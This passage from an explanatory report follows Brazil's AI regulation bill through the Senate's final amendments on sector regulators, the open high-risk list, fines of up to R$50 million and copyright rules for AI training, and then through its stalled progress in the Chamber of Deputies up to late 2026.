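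Keeping the SIA was only a partial defeat for business. CNI had wanted sector agencies to regulate AI, and most of that was already in the bill before CNI's lawyer spoke in September. She still worried that the ANPD and a sector agency would issue overlapping rules. Gomes addressed part of this concern in the final week by partially accepting amendments 156 and 160, from Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus. Article 47 now sets out the sector agencies' powers and confines the ANPD to a "residual" role where no such agency exists, according to the Senado Federal's transcript of 5 December. Brasil de Fato also reported that day that the sector agencies would keep the main regulatory role.

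Some overlap will remain. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants would answer to the Central Bank for the AI system and still answer to the ANPD for its use of personal data.

Business did not get seats in the SIA. Amendment 150 would have added representatives of the employers' confederations, which include CNI. Gomes rejected it, arguing that the SIA coordinates public bodies rather than representing different sectors. That is a sensible reason to keep companies away from decisions about their own fines. But his description was slightly oversimplified, since Brasil de Fato listed self-regulatory organizations and experts among the system's members. Industry may still have some influence through them.

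### The high-risk list stays open

CNI wanted a closed list, and ABES wanted to delete article 15, which lets regulators add to the list. Gomes refused both. He told the committee that a closed list would make the law static. He also argued that it would be unfair to companies whose products were listed, because competitors with equally dangerous but unlisted products would escape the extra duties. He said this could hurt Brazilian industry.

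The second argument is a good answer to CNI because it appeals to the interests of CNI's members. But an open list could also hurt them. A manufacturer might spend two years developing a system that is not high-risk, and a regulator might then add its use to the list just before launch.

Gomes partly conceded this point by accepting part of amendment 172, from Mecias de Jesus. He added a clause to article 16 that strengthens the regulators' duty to give reasons and account for their decisions when they identify new high-risk uses. The manufacturer could use those reasons to challenge the decision in court, but it could not stop a regulator that had good reasons. A similar concession, from amendment 167, requires regulators to consider a system's life cycle when they write rules on impact assessments.

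The new article 78 requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating. Gomes added it partly in response to a proposal on interactive AI, a subject he thought needed more discussion before the Senate regulated it.

### Fines of up to R$50 million

Regulators can fine a company up to R$50 million (about US$9 million) per infraction. For private companies, the fine also cannot exceed 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year. A group with revenue of R$500 million could be fined at most R$10 million per infraction, and the R$50 million limit matters only for groups with revenue above R$2.5 billion. Brazil's data protection law has the same two limits. For a large company, an order to suspend a system could easily cost more than the fine.

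Gomes rejected amendment 173, on sanctions, because it resembled four amendments he had already considered (23, 25, 111 and 138). He said his earlier analysis had addressed multiple penalties for the same conduct. By then, penalties were no longer among ABES's main complaints.

### What the copyright rules require

Industry's clearest defeat was on copyright. Brasscom's joint letter of 3 December 2024 asked senators to delete the bill's copyright rules and discuss them separately or, failing that, to recognize AI training as legal while letting rights holders opt out. The Senate kept the rules and did not adopt the alternative.

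| Subject | Senate text | Joint letter |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers must give information about the protected content they used (article 62) | Objected to disclosure of training datasets |
| Mining without permission or payment | Only for certain institutions, such as research bodies, museums and libraries (article 63) | Legal for everybody, unless the rights holder opts out |
| Right to refuse | Rights holders can forbid other uses in AI development (article 64) | Rights holders can opt out |
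| Payment | Developers must pay for protected content they use in mining, training or development (article 65) | No duty to pay |

Mining here means using software to copy and analyze large amounts of text or other data. The article 63 exception also covers journalism, archives and educational organizations if they obtained the material lawfully, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. It does not cover a company that trains a model in order to sell it.

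If a newspaper in Recife had put thirty years of articles online, the letter's proposal would let a developer copy the archive for free unless the newspaper had objected, for example with a machine-readable notice. The Senate text would require a commercial developer to pay and would let the newspaper refuse the use of its articles altogether. The bill sets no price. Rights holders would negotiate payment directly or collectively, with the developer's size as one of the factors in calculating it.

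### Whether the rules would stop AI training in Brazil

The joint letter had 22 signatories, including Brasscom, ABES and the American Chamber of Commerce, but not CNI. Nine of the signatories were farming groups, including one for garlic growers. The letter explained the farming groups' interest by warning that less AI training in Brazil would mean fewer and worse tools for farms.

The letter called the proposed rules the strictest in the world for AI training and said they would make commercial training unviable. It cited as alternatives Japan and Singapore, which broadly allow training, and the European Union, which lets rights holders opt out. The comparison supports the claim that Brazil would be stricter than those places, but it does not show that training would become impossible. The letter gave no estimate of licence costs.

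Sérgio Branco, a director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, made a more careful version of the argument at a hearing of Congress's advisory council on media, according to the Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião de 2026 do Conselho de Comunicação Social* (2026). Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the law that applies is that of the country where someone claims protection. If an American company copied the Recife newspaper's archive in the United States, the newspaper would have to rely on American law, and some courts there have treated training as fair use, which requires no payment. A start-up that trained its model in São Paulo would have to pay, so Brazil could lose both the training and the payments, then import the finished models.

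To address this serious problem with article 65, Congress could try to apply the duty to every model sold in Brazil, wherever it was trained, but Branco thought that might conflict with international law. He added that large technology companies could afford licences more easily than start-ups or non-profits, so even a rule that reached foreign developers might reduce competition. He suggested gentler or gradual payment rules for smaller developers.

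Branco did not want to drop the chapter. He supported disclosure of training data sources, a broader freedom to mine data, and payment for uses outside that freedom.

### What the late amendments changed

In the final week, Gomes accepted one copyright amendment in full, Efraim Filho's amendment 191, and parts of seven others. He rejected four. He said the changes balanced the interests of the sectors involved without placing undue restrictions on copyright, but he did not tell the committee what each one changed. The bill kept the duties to disclose and to pay.

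The disclosure duty may have become lighter. ABES complained on 2 December that article 62 would make developers identify every work they had used. In 2026, Branco described the article as requiring summaries, and said a complete list would be impossible because many works, such as most photographs, have no title. If ABES had read the November draft correctly, it won part of its fallback position on copyright.

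Amendment 161, a rejected proposal from Jesus, would have been a larger concession. It would have allowed mining for the research or development of AI systems without limiting the exception to particular institutions. Developers would have needed lawful access to the material, and could have shared copies only for purposes such as checking results. These conditions closely follow the Copyright Act of Singapore, one of the countries the joint letter cited as models. The senator and the business groups evidently drew on the same foreign example, though that does not show who suggested it to whom.

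Another amendment from that side of the Senate, also by Mecias de Jesus, would have helped rights holders by letting them forbid the use of their works easily, one work at a time and by automated means. An automated signal would also have helped developers, who could then have filtered out those works before training.

### How artists defended the chapter

Artists' organizations had been asking for these rules since at least April 2024. Groups from the arts, publishing and journalism, joined by the Brazilian bar association's copyright commission, asked senators for consent, control and payment in a letter published by the record companies' association, Pro-Música Brasil (2024). They said the bill needed these rules to prevent artists, academics and journalists from losing their rights.

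On 5 December Randolfe Rodrigues told the committee about another letter, in which well-known artists backed Gomes's report. He read out dozens of names, including the musicians Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Chico Buarque and the actor Fernanda Torres. He also pointed out that the constitution protects authors' rights.

Humberto Costa made the economic case, saying that every industry has to obtain its raw materials and comparing creative work to the iron a metal company needs. The comparison is imperfect because training a model on a song does not use up the song. But the model may produce music that competes with the songwriter's, which is a good reason for payment. Branco raised the same danger and noticed a gap in the bill. Under Article 65, payment goes to whoever holds the rights, so a songwriter who has signed them away to a publisher could lose work to the model and receive nothing.

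The campaign probably helped keep the copyright chapter in the bill. Artists attended the vote on 10 December, and protecting the copyright rules was one reason government senators accepted the deal to drop separate votes. Business groups had no comparable allies on this issue. Opposition senators who cared strongly about online speech did not make copyright a condition of their support.

### How industry responded

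Before the committee voted, Gomes thanked organizations that he said had supported his work and the text. They included the bank federation Febraban, Fiesp and CNI, which he said had "indicated convergence with the text and with recommendations". But days earlier, Brasil de Fato had named CNI among the bill's opponents, and Núcleo reported that Gomes had rejected CNI's proposals.

These accounts can all be true. CNI had already gained a voluntary preliminary assessment, weaker protections for workers and a larger role for sector agencies, so it could accept the text while still asking for changes. The word "recommendations" suggests that it did. Gomes also thanked Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which disliked several of his concessions, so his thanks did not mean that a group fully approved of the text. The description of CNI's position also came from Gomes rather than from CNI itself.

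ABES had been less satisfied. In its paper of 2 December, it acknowledged progress since the July version but said problems remained (ABES, 2024). The Senate then met ABES's demand on feeds but not its main demand on copyright. It is less clear how ABES, Brasscom and CNI judged the final result as a whole.

In August 2025 FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais and one of CNI's regional counterparts, published a study of how the Senate text might affect companies. It said that the lack of a specific law created legal uncertainty, and it saw a need for clear regulation that would promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights. FIEMG therefore supported having an AI law, though not necessarily every rule in this one, a position very different from the calls to start again that senators had heard in mid-2024.

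### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee on 29 April 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). A transcript from the Câmara dos Deputados shows that deputies from several parties requested a hearing on generative AI, copyright and information integrity, so two subjects that had divided the Senate were open again.

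On 2 September 2025 the Ministry of Culture defended the copyright chapter in a presentation available from the Câmara dos Deputados. It argued that clear rules would also protect AI companies, which otherwise faced expensive lawsuits with unpredictable results. It suggested treating protected content as a business input that would earn developers a tax credit, and building a database of rights holders and their opt-outs. The tax credit would partly address the complaint about cost, though at taxpayers' expense.

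The government also sent Congress a separate bill on AI governance. The bill's text, as given in *Indicação 121/2025* (2026), a paper from the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB), keeps the ANPD and the sector agencies in the SIA. It adds a council, the CBIA, that would advise the president and approve strategic guidelines for the regulators to carry out. The government probably used a separate bill because only the president can propose laws that create federal bodies. The bill keeps the division of work that CNI wanted, but it would not address ABES's complaint that the executive already had too much power.

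The demand to take copyright out of the bill persists. In July 2026 IAB's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026) examined the possibility of the Chamber deleting the whole copyright section, articles 62 to 66. That would give Brasscom and ABES their first choice from December 2024. Senators could still restore the section, because a bill that the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate.

This helps to explain why the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted an agreement with the Senate first. On 9 June 2026 he ruled out a vote that week, saying that Ribeiro had not finished his report, that other business was blocking the voting agenda and that talks with the Senate were continuing (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

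Ribeiro had still not presented the report when the media council held its hearing on 3 August, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Without it, nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether he would delete the copyright section, close the high-risk list or reduce the fines. Caldero (2026) wrote in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* on 5 November that the bill was still in the Chamber and would still make AI developers pay rights holders.

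The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate carry over to the next legislature, but special committees do not. If deputies do not vote before then, the new Chamber will have to decide who takes over Ribeiro's work.
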